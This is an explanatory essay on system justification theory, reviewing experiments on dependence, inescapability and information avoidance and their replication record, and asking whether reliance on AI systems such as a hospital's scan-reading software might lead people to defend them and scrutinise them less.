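# Will dependence on AI systems make people defend them and weaken oversight?

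## What does system justification theory say about dependence?

System justification theory, from social psychology, seeks to explain why people defend the arrangements they live under, even those that serve them badly. It predicts that this tendency grows stronger when people depend on a system and cannot easily leave it, which makes it relevant to AI. For example, a hospital's radiology department might have let an AI system do the first reading of every scan for several years. The department now has fewer radiologists, the younger ones have never worked without the system, and appointments are scheduled around its speed. If a report then showed that the system misses a certain kind of tumour, the staff could examine the system more closely or avoid looking into the problem. An office that runs its payroll through an AI agent could face the same choice, as could someone who relies on a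 chatbot to manage an illness.

In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay predict that people who depend on an authority will trust it more and avoid information that might undermine that trust. They grant that the intuitive expectation is the opposite, since people with the most to lose from a fault have the most reason to look for it. Psychologists have tested their prediction in experiments, but dispute how well the results replicate. The prediction comes from system justification theory, which began with a rather different subject.

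### From stereotypes to systems

In *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, Jost and Banaji (1994) tried to explain why members of disadvantaged groups often share other people's low opinion of them. Psychologists already had two explanations of what stereotypes are for, but neither accounted for this.

The older explanation, ego-justification, is that people think ill of others to defend their own position or conduct. This explains why a rich man would call the poor lazy, but not why a poor man would, since he gains nothing by it, or why people hold firm views about groups they have never met or wronged. Group-justification, an idea Jost and Banaji trace chiefly to the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, is that people think ill of outsiders to defend their own group. This can explain a person's views about groups he has never met, since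 others in his own group have met them. But it still doesn't explain why a poor man would think the poor are lazy, and it doesn't easily explain why men and women hold much the same stereotypes of the sexes when their interests in the matter differ.

Jost and Banaji therefore proposed a further process, system justification, by which people come to see existing social arrangements as legitimate "even at the expense of personal and group interest". For example, people who believe the poor are lazy can see the distribution of money as roughly fair and feel no need to be angry about it. Jost and Banaji took the term "false consciousness" from Marxist and feminist writing to describe beliefs that run against the holder's interests and so help to keep the holder at a disadvantage.

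The theory has since expanded well beyond stereotypes. Jost (2019), in *A quarter century of system justification theory*, says it now covers judgements of fairness, opinions on policy, and whole political and religious ideologies. The theory also defines "system" broadly. Jost, Liviatan and colleagues, in *System Justification*, borrow the sociologist Talcott Parsons's definition of a social system as a structured network of relations between people, and apply it to families, organisations and unwritten norms as well as nations. Wakslak, Jost and Bauer (2011), in *Spreading Rationalization*, also include systems ranging from families and circles of friends to the institutions of a whole society.

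A hospital is plainly a system in this sense. So is the working arrangement around a piece of software, which includes the vendor, the managers who bought it, the staff who act on its outputs, and the rules about who may overrule it. The software alone is not a system. Anyone extending the theory to AI must therefore either apply it to this arrangement or assume that people treat the software itself as they would an institution.

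### Justifying a system and putting up with it

The central claim of system justification theory is that people are motivated to think well of the systems they live under, often without being aware of it. Jost (2021), in *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, describes these as the systems on which people "depend for their existence and livelihood". By then, dependence had become part of the theory's basic statement and was no longer just a factor that strengthens the tendency.

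Aaron Kay, a Duke University psychologist who did much of the work on dependence, says that people who justify the status quo do more than acquiesce to it. In *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about his research, he calls justification "pro-active" and says people come to see the status quo as "what should be". Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018) call this "injunctification" in *System justification*.

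The difference between resignation and system justification matters because people in either state can behave alike for months. A resigned radiologist thinks the AI system is poor but keeps using it because complaints get nowhere. A colleague who justifies the system, as the theory describes, has come to think that a good department ought to read scans this way. Neither complains, so a manager who counted complaints or hours of use could not tell them apart. When a report of missed tumours arrives, the resigned radiologist believes it at once and would probably welcome an inspector, while the colleague starts looking for faults in the report.

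Some critics doubt that people are motivated to justify the system. People may simply absorb favourable beliefs from those around them, or acknowledge how things stand, as a losing football team admits that it lost. Jost concedes that some justification is passive, but he objects to the football comparison because a team that says "we lost" rather than "we were cheated" has already accepted the rules and the referee as legitimate. He is right about that, but the remark doesn't show that the players wanted to accept them.

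Cognitive dissonance, a related theory that Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s, concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions, which they often relieve by rationalising what they have done. According to Jost and colleagues, dissonance theory covers things people chose, whereas system justification extends to arrangements they had no say in. If an executive signed the contract for a diagnostic AI system, both theories would predict that she defends it. The nurses on the ward mostly had no choice, so if they defended the system too, that would be stronger evidence of system justification.

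None of these authors thinks that people always justify their systems. Jost thinks the disadvantaged usually support the system less than the advantaged do, because supporting it conflicts with their own interests, and that the amount of support that remains needs explaining. He complains that critics keep attributing to him the view that the disadvantaged usually support it more.

### Four conditions that strengthen the tendency

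Kay and Friesen (2011), in *On Social Stability and Social Change*, call the motive to justify a system "highly contextual" and name four conditions that strengthen it: threat to the system, dependence on the system, being unable to escape it, and low personal control.

Threat is the most familiar condition that leads people to defend a system. George W. Bush's approval was falling before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and soared afterwards, as did support for Congress and the police, even though the attacks had not improved Congress's performance. Criticism can also work as a threat, especially when it comes from an outsider, so a newspaper exposé of a hospital's AI system might at first make staff more loyal to the system. The defensiveness Jost describes is a short-term response, and he adds that criticism probably does wear down a system's legitimacy in the long run.

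In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jost illustrates dependence with the example of people with families to feed, who seldom have the luxury of criticising their bosses. This example alone shows only prudence, since a worker can keep quiet and still despise the boss. The theory makes the stronger claim that the worker comes to think the boss's authority is deserved. Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) make this claim in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, emphasising a "subjective sense of dependence". Needing a system is different from using it a lot. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening, but could manage with a cookbook, does not depend on it. A department depends on AI if it could not clear its queue of scans without it, even if half the staff never use the software.

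Inescapability is the belief that a system is hard or impossible to leave. Laurin (2008), in *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, treats a system as inevitable if people cannot leave it or if it is unlikely to change. She reasons that people can easily live with unfairness in a system they will soon be rid of, but are threatened by it in a system that will rule their lives indefinitely, and that explaining the unfairness away removes the threat. She compares this to being in a couple, where people who see few good alternatives to their partner are more committed, and committed people judge their partner's lapses more kindly.

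Dependence and inescapability tend to occur together, but either can exist without the other. A commuter may need the bus but have two bus companies to choose from, while an employee may be stuck with an expenses program that nobody needs. An office might need a language model to work but be able to change supplier in an afternoon.

The last condition is low personal control, the feeling that one cannot steer what happens in one's life. The psychologist Suzanne Hoogeveen gives the example of a devout Catholic who prays for God to heal her sick son because she can do little for him herself. Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) argue in *God and the government* that people support governments partly for the same reason. Here the helplessness need not have anything to do with the system that gains support. For example, a man who has lost control of his health might become more willing to trust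 his government.

The list varies. Friesen and colleagues also mention confidence in the system, and Jost adds how long it has existed, but dependence and inescapability appear in every version.

### Why needing something might lead to trusting it

There are two explanations for why people defend what they depend on, and they are easy to confuse. The simpler one is discomfort. Shepherd and Kay argue that actively criticising something one depends on is unpleasant, and that people escape this feeling by seeing the thing as more legitimate and trustworthy. A radiologist who takes the report of missed tumours seriously has to think about every scan she passed this year. If the department has nobody to re-read them, she can do little about the worry, so it is easier to doubt the report. Jost and colleagues say that justification has a "palliative function", meaning that it makes people feel better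 about their situation without improving it. They quote W. H. Auden, who thought that factory workers would become revolutionaries after six months away from the factory, because only then would they see what they had been putting up with.

The other explanation is compensatory control theory, and it starts further back. People need to believe that the world is orderly, because effort makes sense only where causes have predictable effects. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Who needs control?*, describe what follows a loss of personal control in three stages:

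1. The person's belief that the world is orderly and predictable comes under threat.
2. The person shores the belief up, for instance by leaning on something outside that appears to be in charge, such as God or the government.
3. With order restored, the person regains a sense of personal control and goes back to pursuing goals.

This kind of trust serves a psychological function, which would explain why people so dislike evidence against the authority they trust.

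Gibbs and colleagues also report two complications that matter for AI. The first is that the outside power people believe in can be hostile. People who feel little control are also readier to believe in conspiracies by hostile groups, presumably because a plot would mean that someone planned what is happening. So a person who feels helpless in the face of AI might come to trust the companies that build it, or might decide that those companies secretly run everything. Compensatory control theory alone does not predict which. The second complication is cultural. The vast majority of the research comes from Western countries, where people tend to think of themselves as separate individuals who act on the world. Gibbs and colleagues expect a loss of personal control to be less alarming where people see themselves mainly as members of a group, so they would have less to compensate for.

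Shepherd and Kay combine both explanations in one sequence. When an issue such as energy policy or a recession seems too complex, people "outsource" it to the government. They then feel dependent on the government, so they trust it, and they avoid learning more about the issue to protect that trust. They remain as ignorant as before, so the sequence can repeat. People may well respond to AI models in the same way, since hardly any users could explain how the models work.

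However, *Change We Can Believe In*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, proposes that people also want to improve their systems over time, which makes bad news attractive because it shows what needs fixing. This motive should outweigh the wish to defend the system when the system looks changeable. If so, the radiologists might read the fault report eagerly when the vendor issues corrections every week, but leave it unopened when the hospital is locked into the same model for five years.

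### From trust to weaker oversight

The worry about AI can now be put as a chain of three claims:

- Dependence on an AI system raises its perceived legitimacy.
- Higher legitimacy lowers scrutiny, meaning that people look less for faults, whether by checking outputs or by seeking out critical information.
- Lower scrutiny weakens oversight, meaning the rules, institutions and people with authority to inspect, correct or stop the system.

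The first two claims are roughly Shepherd and Kay's, applied to an AI system instead of the government. The third is a further inference. Jost's view that system justification usually acts as "a brake on social change" gives it some support, but discouraging protest is not the same as making regulators lax.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. Dependence may lead people to resent a system, or to comply with resignation as the first radiologist did, rather than see it as legitimate. A department may think highly of its AI system and still have two doctors re-read a sample of scans every Friday because the hospital's insurer demands it. Users' lack of curiosity does a good deal of harm where an inspector relies on them to report problems, but little where the inspector can demand records and finds the fault without their help.

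The second claim also has a problem, because Shepherd and Kay's argument is about avoiding information and has little bearing on whether people check outputs. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may accept a clean result because she is tired and the system has been right the last four hundred times, not because she has a belief to protect. Researchers call this automation bias, and it could happen even to someone who thought the vendor was dishonest.

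Defending a system, failing to check it and wanting less oversight of it are separate things, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. A chief executive can defend the hospital's AI system to journalists and audit it strictly in private. A doctor can check every scan herself and still oppose outside inspection because it would slow her down. A patient who relies completely on a chatbot and knows she can't check it may want the government to inspect it more for that reason.

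## What happened when experiments made people feel dependent or unable to leave?

Most of the experimental evidence that dependence makes people defend a system comes from four papers published from 2009 to 2012, three of which Kay co-wrote. In most of the experiments, researchers randomly assigned participants to read texts that gave different impressions of a country or subject, then asked for their opinions. Because the assignment was random, the text is the most likely cause of any difference between the groups.

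Only Shepherd and Kay also tested whether people then avoid information. The other three papers are about the first claim in the chain, that people see a system as more legitimate when they depend on it or can't leave it.

### Making people feel dependent

According to Shepherd and Kay, the experiments in *Inequality, Discrimination, and the Power of the Status Quo* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2009) made participants feel more dependent on their country or university. In Study 2, people who felt more dependent on either one gave more support to its funding decisions. In Study 3, feeling dependent made people more willing to defend the make-up of their governing body. Day and Fiske (2017) cite the paper as evidence that people who are motivated to justify a system can come to see a large number of rich politicians as the way things ought to be.

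These measures suit the theory well. A student can put up with her university without thinking that it divides its budget correctly, so her support for the budget suggests more than resignation. The manipulation is the weak point, because it is hard to make people feel dependent on an institution without also reminding them of what it gives them. They may have supported it out of gratitude.

*More than fair* (van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost, 2011) reports three field studies and two experiments on "outcome dependence", which means needing an authority for results one cares about. In the field studies, people who depended more on an educational, political or legal authority also saw it as more legitimate. The researchers measured legitimacy by people's trust and confidence in the authority, their willingness to give it power and their deference to it. One of the settings was a water shortage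 in California, according to *Fairness matters when responding to disasters* (Mazepus and van Leeuwen, 2019). In Mazepus and van Leeuwen's own experiment in five European countries, however, dependence on a government made it seem less legitimate.

Field studies like these can't settle whether dependence makes people view an authority more favourably or the reverse. A farmer who already trusts the water authority may choose to rely on it, while a suspicious neighbour drills a well. One of the three field studies was a panel, which questioned the same people more than once, and this helps a little. The experiments help more because the researchers decided who would be dependent. Participants who were made more dependent saw the authority as more legitimate and agreed more readily to its additional requests.

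Agreeing to requests is weak evidence by itself, since anyone who depends on an authority has practical reasons to stay on good terms with it. But the dependent participants also judged their outcomes more favourably, even though both groups received the same outcomes. The researchers' analysis traced this to legitimacy, as people who saw the authority as more legitimate thought better of what it gave them. If AI models have the same effect, a user who can't do without a chatbot would rate its answer more highly than someone who could get the answer elsewhere, and would scrutinise it less well even without avoiding any information.

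Van der Toorn and colleagues found that fair procedures and good outcomes also raised legitimacy, and that dependence had an effect beyond both. An authority that people depend on could therefore still lose their support by treating them badly.

The same research group's 2015 paper on powerlessness reports five further studies and comes closer to everyday dependence. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor as more legitimate. In two of the experiments, the researchers prompted people to feel powerless, and van der Toorn reports that these people justified the social system more, even after seeing explanations of race, class and gender gaps that challenged it. The employees are a better guide to a hospital department than people in a laboratory, because their dependence was real and had presumably lasted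 for years. But the finding about employees is again a correlation. People who respect their boss may stay in a job longer and so come to depend on its income, for example to pay a mortgage.

### Telling people that they were stuck

*Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments on how people respond to a system they can't easily leave. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo* describes one of them. The researchers told half of 28 Canadian women that emigrating would soon get easier, and the rest that it would get harder. All the women then read about inequality between Canadian men and women, including that men's starting salaries were 20 percent higher. Those told that leaving would get harder were less likely to blame the inequality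 on a problem with their country.

Laurin gives detailed results in her 2008 thesis for what appears to be the same experiment. The women rated two explanations of the gap from 1 to 9. One, "genuine differences between men and women", excuses the system, and the other, "unfairness in Canadian society", blames it. Women who had read that leaving would be hard rated the "genuine differences" explanation 5.23 on average, compared with 3.07 for the others.

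Psychologists can judge the size of such a difference by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. They call the result *d* and conventionally treat 0.5 as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. Here *d* is about 1, so if we picked a woman at random from each group, the one who felt stuck would give the higher rating about three times in four. The effect on the other explanation, unfairness, was smaller. The women who felt stuck gave it an average rating of 5.15, compared with 6.43 in the other group, and this difference could more easily be due to chance.

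The women who felt free to leave Canada blamed unfairness much more than genuine differences. Those who felt stuck gave the two explanations about equal weight, so they still held Canada partly responsible. The paragraph about emigration therefore softened criticism of the country without making anyone enthusiastic about it.

Laurin saw that people might simply assume a country is fair if it is hard to leave, without any motive to defend it. To test this, she gave 62 Canadian women similar materials. Half read that Canada was becoming hard to leave and half read the same about Germany, and each woman then explained a gap between men and women in one of the two countries. If the women were only making an assumption, they should apply it to Germany too, but if they were defending the system they lived under, they should make excuses only for Canada.

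According to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit*, the effect "vanished" when the country was Germany. The averages in Laurin's thesis are less clear. Women who had read that Canada was hard to leave rated genuine differences about one point higher as an explanation of the Canadian gap (5.35 against 4.36), and women who had read the same about Germany did so for the German gap (4.14 against 3.13). Neither difference was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce one at least as large more than 5 percent of the time. Canada stood out only on the unfairness explanation, where ratings fell by 1.25 points for Canada and 0.61 for Germany. Each group had only about fifteen women, far too few to tell a missing effect from a somewhat smaller one, so this experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation.

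The men in Laurin's thesis are better evidence against the idea that people assume a country is fair if it is hard to leave. That assumption should have affected men and women alike. Like the 28 women she tested, the 26 men came to think that leaving Canada would be difficult, but they did not become readier to excuse the gap. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant. Laurin's explanation is that unfairness to women did not threaten the men, so they had nothing to explain away.

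If this carries over to AI, people will mainly excuse the faults that could hurt them. A patient who has only one hospital to go to would want to believe that the hospital's AI system reads scans like hers well, while an official in another city would find it easier to judge the system on the evidence.

Laurin also ran two experiments with a less direct measure. She asked people whether they would support, vote to fund, volunteer for or give money to six community programmes, including a soup kitchen and a crisis hotline. She reasoned that backing such programmes means admitting that something in society needs fixing, so people who are justifying the system should back them less. In one of these experiments, with 35 students, those who read a paragraph saying that leaving Canada would become harder rated their support at 5.35 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.00 for the others. When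 she tested the same paragraph on other people, it changed neither their mood nor how strongly they identified with Canada, so these are unlikely to explain the result.

In the other experiment, with 43 people, Laurin varied whether Canada seemed likely to change, using forecasts of how many women would be running companies in 2010. She concludes that people backed the programmes more when they expected change, even change for the worse. But her results section reports the opposite, with average support of 5.45 among people who expected no change and 4.86 among those who expected it. This is presumably a labelling error, but it makes the experiment hard to rely on.

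In the last of the three published experiments, the researchers used the participants' own university instead of their country and measured defence differently. They again found that people defended a system more when it was hard to leave. A university is closer than a country to the kind of organisation that might lock itself into an AI supplier. Shepherd and Kay, summarising the paper, add that people became more critical of those who criticised the system. In a workplace, this could matter more than private opinion, because a department that criticises colleagues for reporting faults will hear of fewer faults.

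Laurin suggests that poverty can trap people just as policy can, so the poor might be the most motivated to defend a system that treats them worst. But her participants were people on a Canadian campus who could still leave and had only read that leaving would get harder. The Association for Psychological Science gives the example of Soviet Jews, many of whom formed dissident groups and attacked the whole regime when they were refused exit visas. Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons later explored when people resist a restriction instead of rationalising it. The association's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* reports that people rebel if they think there is a way out.

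### From a confusing subject to an unread article

Shepherd and Kay made a subject hard to understand, rather than telling participants that they depended on the government. The researchers expected that confused people would leave the subject to the government and feel dependent as a result.

In Study 1, 48 students read about two obscure experimental technologies, Plasma Toroid Fusion and Electrodynamic Fusion. Half read a plain description and half read one full of jargon, which they found harder to follow. All the students then rated how much they trusted Canada's energy agencies to manage these technologies. Those who had read the jargon trusted the agencies more, averaging 6.31 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.39 for the others (*d* = 0.61, *p* = .04). If the description had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

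Shepherd and Kay find this surprising, because a more complex technology should be harder for anyone to manage, including the government. But there is a more ordinary explanation, since the students had read that the agencies were made up of scientists as well as politicians and policymakers. Having just found fusion too hard to understand, they may well have concluded that it was a job for experts, and thought better of the agencies for employing some.

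Study 2 partly answers this objection. This time 46 students read about cellulosic biofuel, and the jargon again raised trust in the agencies (5.37 against 4.53, *d* = 0.61, *p* = .05). The students then read that scientists and engineers only provide information, while politicians make the final decisions about energy. Those who had read the jargon were more favourable to this arrangement (4.17 against 3.37, *d* = 0.64, *p* = .04), and respect for experts does not easily explain that difference. But 4.17 is below the middle of a nine-point scale, so even these students did not like the arrangement much.

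Shepherd and Kay also tested whether dependence explained the rise in trust. Before asking about trust, they showed the students pictures of two figures labelled "public" and "government", and asked how well each picture represented their relationship. The students who had read the jargon rated the pictures of dependence as more fitting than the other students did (5.13 against 4.28, *d* = 0.68, *p* = .03). Their ratings of pictures that showed affection or equality did not change, so they had not simply warmed to the government.

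The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. Suppose researchers give half of a group strong coffee in the evening, and the coffee drinkers make more mistakes at work the next day. To test whether lost sleep explains the mistakes, the researchers check whether the coffee drinkers slept less and whether, among people who drank the same thing, those who slept less made more mistakes. They then multiply the two effects to estimate how much of the coffee's effect came through lost sleep.

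A well-known weakness of this method is that the researchers randomly assign who gets coffee but not how well people sleep. Someone with a sick child sleeps badly and also makes mistakes because she is worried, and the analysis will count all of her mistakes as effects of the lost sleep.

Study 2 randomly assigned the jargon but only measured how dependent students felt. As predicted, the jargon raised felt dependence, and students who felt more dependent trusted the government more. But a student who grew up thinking that the government looks after people might choose the pictures of dependence and also trust the energy agencies, without either causing the other. So the step from dependence to trust, which matters most for AI, is only a correlation in this study. The evidence that dependence itself causes people to think better of an authority comes from the experiments that varied it directly,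 by Kay, Gaucher and colleagues and by van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost.

In Study 3, Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans, this time not a student sample, how complex they found the management of energy resources. Some participants then read that the United States had enough recoverable oil for 240 years, and others read that it had enough for only 40. To measure avoidance, Shepherd and Kay had them rate statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is".

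Among people who had read that the oil would run out in 40 years, those who found the subject more complex were keener to avoid it. Among those who had read that it would last 240 years, there was no significant link. The result fits the idea that people avoid a subject they find threatening. Boredom explains it less well, because a boring subject should be about as boring whichever date the shortage arrives. However, Shepherd and Kay did not vary complexity in this study, and people who say that energy policy is too complex for them may differ from others in many ways, such as how anxious bad news makes them. They also measured neither dependence nor trust.

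Study 4 tested avoidance more thoroughly, with more complicated results. In early 2011, while the economy was still recovering from a recession, 197 Americans read about how an economy works. Half read a blogger's plain account, and half read part of an economics book that describes the economy as a complex, nonlinear dynamic system. They rated how directly the recession affected them, then rated how much they would like to read each of nine articles based on its title. Three titles suggested good news, three suggested bad news, and three were too vague to tell. The participants believed that they might later have to read one of the articles they preferred.

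Among people who read the plain account, those most affected by the recession were the most interested in the bad news, as one would expect. Among people who read the difficult account, the most affected were no more interested than anyone else. Strongly affected people who read the difficult account were therefore less interested in the bad-news articles (*d* = 0.34, *p* = .02) and the vague articles (*d* = 0.35, *p* = .02) than those who read the plain one. The good-news articles showed no such difference. If the difficult account had merely put people off economics, they should have lost interest in the good news as well.

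Among people who read the difficult account, those affected were about as interested in bad news as those unaffected. A personal stake increased interest only among readers of the plain account, so "avoidance" is a rather strong word for this result. A lack of interest can still do harm if it keeps a person from learning about a fault that affects her.

Among people whom the recession had hardly touched, the effect was the reverse, and those who had read the difficult account wanted the bad-news articles more than those who had read the plain one (*d* = 0.32, *p* = .03). The two effects are about the same size, so they would roughly cancel out in the whole sample. Shepherd and Kay had predicted avoidance among the people most affected, but not this reversal. Perhaps people find a puzzling subject attractive when they have little to lose from it. The same pattern would be bad in the case of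 AI, because curious bystanders would read the critical reports, while people who relied on the system would be less likely to.

Shepherd and Kay believe that people passed over the bad news to protect their faith in the government. They did not measure trust or dependence in Study 4, so they infer this motive from how threatening the titles were. Before the study, 62 other people had rated, on a nine-point scale, how much each title seemed to challenge the idea that the government can manage the economy. The bad-news titles scored 4.80, the vague ones 3.46 and the good-news ones 3.03. The vague titles were only slightly more threatening than the good-news ones, yet strongly affected people lost interest in them about as much as in the bad news. The explanation works if people avoid anything that might turn out badly, but it fits the results less closely than the bad-news result alone would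 suggest.

In Study 5, Shepherd and Kay measured every step in the chain at once. They gave 58 Canadians the same two descriptions of the economy in the spring of 2010. To measure helplessness, they listed eighteen things a person might do to get through a recession, such as growing vegetables or walking dogs, and counted how many each participant ticked. Then they asked about dependence on the government, trust in it and the wish to avoid news about the economy. All four differences were statistically significant:

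| Measure | Plain description | Complex description | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things one could do to get through the recession (out of 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 | 0.74 |
| Dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the government to manage the economy (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 | 0.75 |
| Wish to avoid news about the economy (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.72 |

In the first row, reading a few paragraphs of difficult economics made people tick fewer ways of saving or earning a little money. This is rather striking, because things like walking a dog don't require understanding the economy. The effect in the last row is more modest than the value of *d* suggests. The average of 3.12 is below the middle of the scale, so even after the complex description, people on the whole still wanted to know how the economy was doing.

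The mediation analysis again fitted the prediction. People who felt more helpless felt more dependent, those who felt more dependent trusted the government more, and those who trusted it more wanted to hear less. Shepherd and Kay also tested a model that put avoidance before trust, and it fitted the data worse. Trust was associated with avoidance only among people who had read the complex description. They take this as a sign that the avoidance was motivated, since those people had a reason to protect their trust.

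Even so, 58 people are very few for testing a chain of five links, and the evidence for the links after the description is correlational, as in Study 2. The participants also answered the questions in the same order as the links in the theory. Someone who has just agreed that people can do nothing "but hope the government can fix things" may feel some pressure to express confidence in the government in the next question.

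### What the designs leave out

In these brief experiments, participants read a few paragraphs and answered some questions, which didn't change how dependent they actually were. Radiologists who have worked with an AI system for years have had longer to get used to it and have lost more of the skill they would need to work without it, but they have also seen its mistakes, so it is hard to say whether they would defend it more or less than the experiments suggest. Shepherd and Kay acknowledge that they have no data over time to show that the cycle of ignorance and avoidance repeats. They also point out that some people respond to feeling dependent with resentment, and mention the then-recent Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street protests. The experimental groups were also small, often fewer than thirty people, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

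Nearly all of the measures were ratings on a scale. The main exceptions are the additional requests that van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost's participants agreed to and, possibly, the article ratings in Study 4. Nobody in Shepherd and Kay's studies had to find an error or decide whether to report one. A person who would "rather not know" how bad the oil situation is might still read an incident report carefully, particularly if reading it was her job.

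The systems in these experiments were mostly governments, universities and other authorities. People grow up under a government and may feel that it owes them something, and citizens of a democracy can vote it out. A software supplier is a business that most of its users never chose and know little about. They may have no loyalty to it to protect, or they may feel loyal to the hospital instead.

None of the experiments measured oversight itself, such as whether people would vote to abolish an inspectorate or cut an auditor's budget. Study 2 probably comes closest. The students had read about a technology they found hard to understand, but their trust went to the government that would manage it. One of the five questions about how Canada makes its energy decisions asked how desirable it was for the government to "manage and regulate" energy, and the students who had read the jargon scored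 higher on the five questions taken together. The closest parallel for AI is a person who finds the technology baffling, leaves it to a regulator and stops reading about it. She would not be asking for less regulation, but she would be less likely to notice if the regulator did its job badly.

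## Do these findings hold up in later tests?

Research on system justification has a poor record on replication. Sotola and Credé (2022) examined 116 papers with 232 samples and estimated that the studies had an average statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, of 16 percent. Roughly speaking, if researchers repeated such studies in the same way with new participants, about one in six would give a significant result. Experiments on threat, in which people typically read criticism of their country, had the lowest predicted rate of replication. They also found that the research had improved since 2015, but most of the experiments on dependence and inescapability came out between 2009 and 2012.

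Sotola and Credé inferred this figure from the published results of 232 studies, using a statistical method called a z-curve, without rerunning the studies. Other researchers have since repeated some of the studies or tested the theory's predictions on much larger samples, which provides a separate check.

### Judging studies by their p-values

A z-curve works because strong and weak studies produce different patterns of p-values. If an effect doesn't exist, one study in twenty will still get a p-value below .05 by chance, and only a fifth of those will get one below .01. Large studies of real effects mostly produce very small p-values. So when a field's published results bunch up just under .05, the studies were probably weak, and those that missed .05 probably weren't published.

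The following example is the author's own calculation and doesn't come from any of these papers. Imagine an experiment with 24 people in each of two groups, about the size of Shepherd and Kay's first study. The difference between the groups varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.29 standard deviations (the square root of 2/24). A significant difference has to be about 2.01 standard errors from zero, so only an effect of about *d* = 0.58 or more will do. If the true effect is 0.3, the experiment will usually find something too small to count, and will reach significance only about 17 percent of the time. For power of 80 percent, the level researchers conventionally aim for, it would need about 175 people per group. The larger experiment would also produce a different spread of p-values:

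| True effect | People per group | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results with *p* below .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | 5% | 20% |
| *d* = 0.3 | 24 | 17% | 33% |
| *d* = 0.3 | 175 | 80% | 73% |

A z-curve applies this reasoning in reverse. The analyst converts each p-value into a z-score, which measures how many standard errors a result lies from zero. A p-value of .05 becomes 1.96, for example, and .01 becomes 2.58. The analyst then sets aside the nonsignificant results, because journals publish too few of them to be a fair sample. A computer searches for the mixture of weak and strong studies that would best reproduce the spread of the remaining scores. The estimate is the average power of that mixture.

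Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the true effect. In the example, a result has to be nearly twice the true effect to be significant, and the average significant result would be about 0.73. Shepherd and Kay's first two studies found effects of 0.61 to 0.68, with p-values between .03 and .05. Those results could come from a true effect of 0.65, or from a true effect of 0.3 and luck. Their fifth study looks more reliable, because most of its differences imply p-values below .01. Laurin's experiment with 28 women needed a difference of about 0.78 for significance, so the effect of about 1 that she found is probably too high, even if she was right about its direction.

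The 16 percent is an average, and individual experiments may have had higher or lower power. Ulrich Schimmack, who helped develop the z-curve, writes on his blog, Replication Index, that the method cannot evaluate the credibility of a single study. The same average could arise if every study had power of 16 percent, or if four-fifths of them tested effects that don't exist and the rest had power of 60 percent. In the second case, the field would contain some solid findings, but no one could identify them from the average.

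Some statisticians and psychologists distrust the method altogether. An anonymous reviewer, whose report Schimmack posted on Replication Index, wrote of "growing concern" about such tools when assessing a manuscript that extended Sotola and Credé's work. Pek and colleagues pointed out that a z-curve can overestimate power if researchers also hold back significant results because the effects look small. Schimmack accepts this in another post on Replication Index, but sees little direct evidence that the practice is widespread. If it did affect the estimate for system justification research, the studies' true power would be even lower than estimated.

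### Threat

Jost lists 38 experiments, published from 2005 onwards, in which criticizing or threatening a system led people to defend it. He compiled the list before the z-curve analysis appeared, to show that people are motivated to justify their systems. The list doesn't settle whether the findings replicate, because a list of successes can't show how many attempts failed. If experiments on threat had 16 percent power, 38 successes would imply about 240 attempts. The number would be lower if researchers tried several analyses of the same data and reported the one that worked.

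Jost's list also shows how much room researchers had to do that. After reading that their society was in decline, people in one experiment preferred domestic products, and people in another disagreed more with a woman because she was described as a feminist. Belief in monogamy rose in some experiments, but only among men. In one study, people who already justified the system strongly disparaged the writer of a critical essay, while those who justified it weakly became keener on domestic products. People may defend a system in whatever way is available to them. But with so many possible outcomes, researchers can easily find one that fits, so the best tests are those in which they name the outcome in advance.

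Kakimoto and Kitamura (2025), in *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor*, preregistered two experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. They took their idea from an experiment that Kay, Jost and Young published in 2005. Its 56 participants read that society was either in decline or doing well. Those who read about decline judged obese people to be lazier (*d* = 0.64) but also more sociable (*d* = 0.47) than the other participants did. According to the theory, calling someone lazy blames that person instead of society for their troubles, and crediting them with a compensating virtue makes society look fairer still.

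In the first Japanese experiment, 228 adults read either that Japan was "stuck in the past" or that it had a bright future, and then rated the poor. They noticed the criticism, rating the first article 5.85 out of 7 for how critical it was and the second 1.97. Those who read the critical article rated the poor only slightly more lazy, sloppy and unhealthy in their habits than the others did (4.62 against 4.46, *d* = 0.13, *p* = .31). The second experiment, with 230 people, used a reaction-time test meant to pick up attitudes that people might not admit to, and the difference was almost zero (*d* = 0.02).

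Kakimoto and Kitamura also gave everyone a standard questionnaire on system justification, which is a more direct test than asking about the poor. People who had read the criticism scored lower than the others in the first experiment (3.66 against 3.96, *p* = .06) and slightly higher in the second (3.72 against 3.56). Neither difference was significant. The critical article's readers may have scored lower in the first experiment because they found it convincing, since they agreed with it more than the other group agreed with the favourable one.

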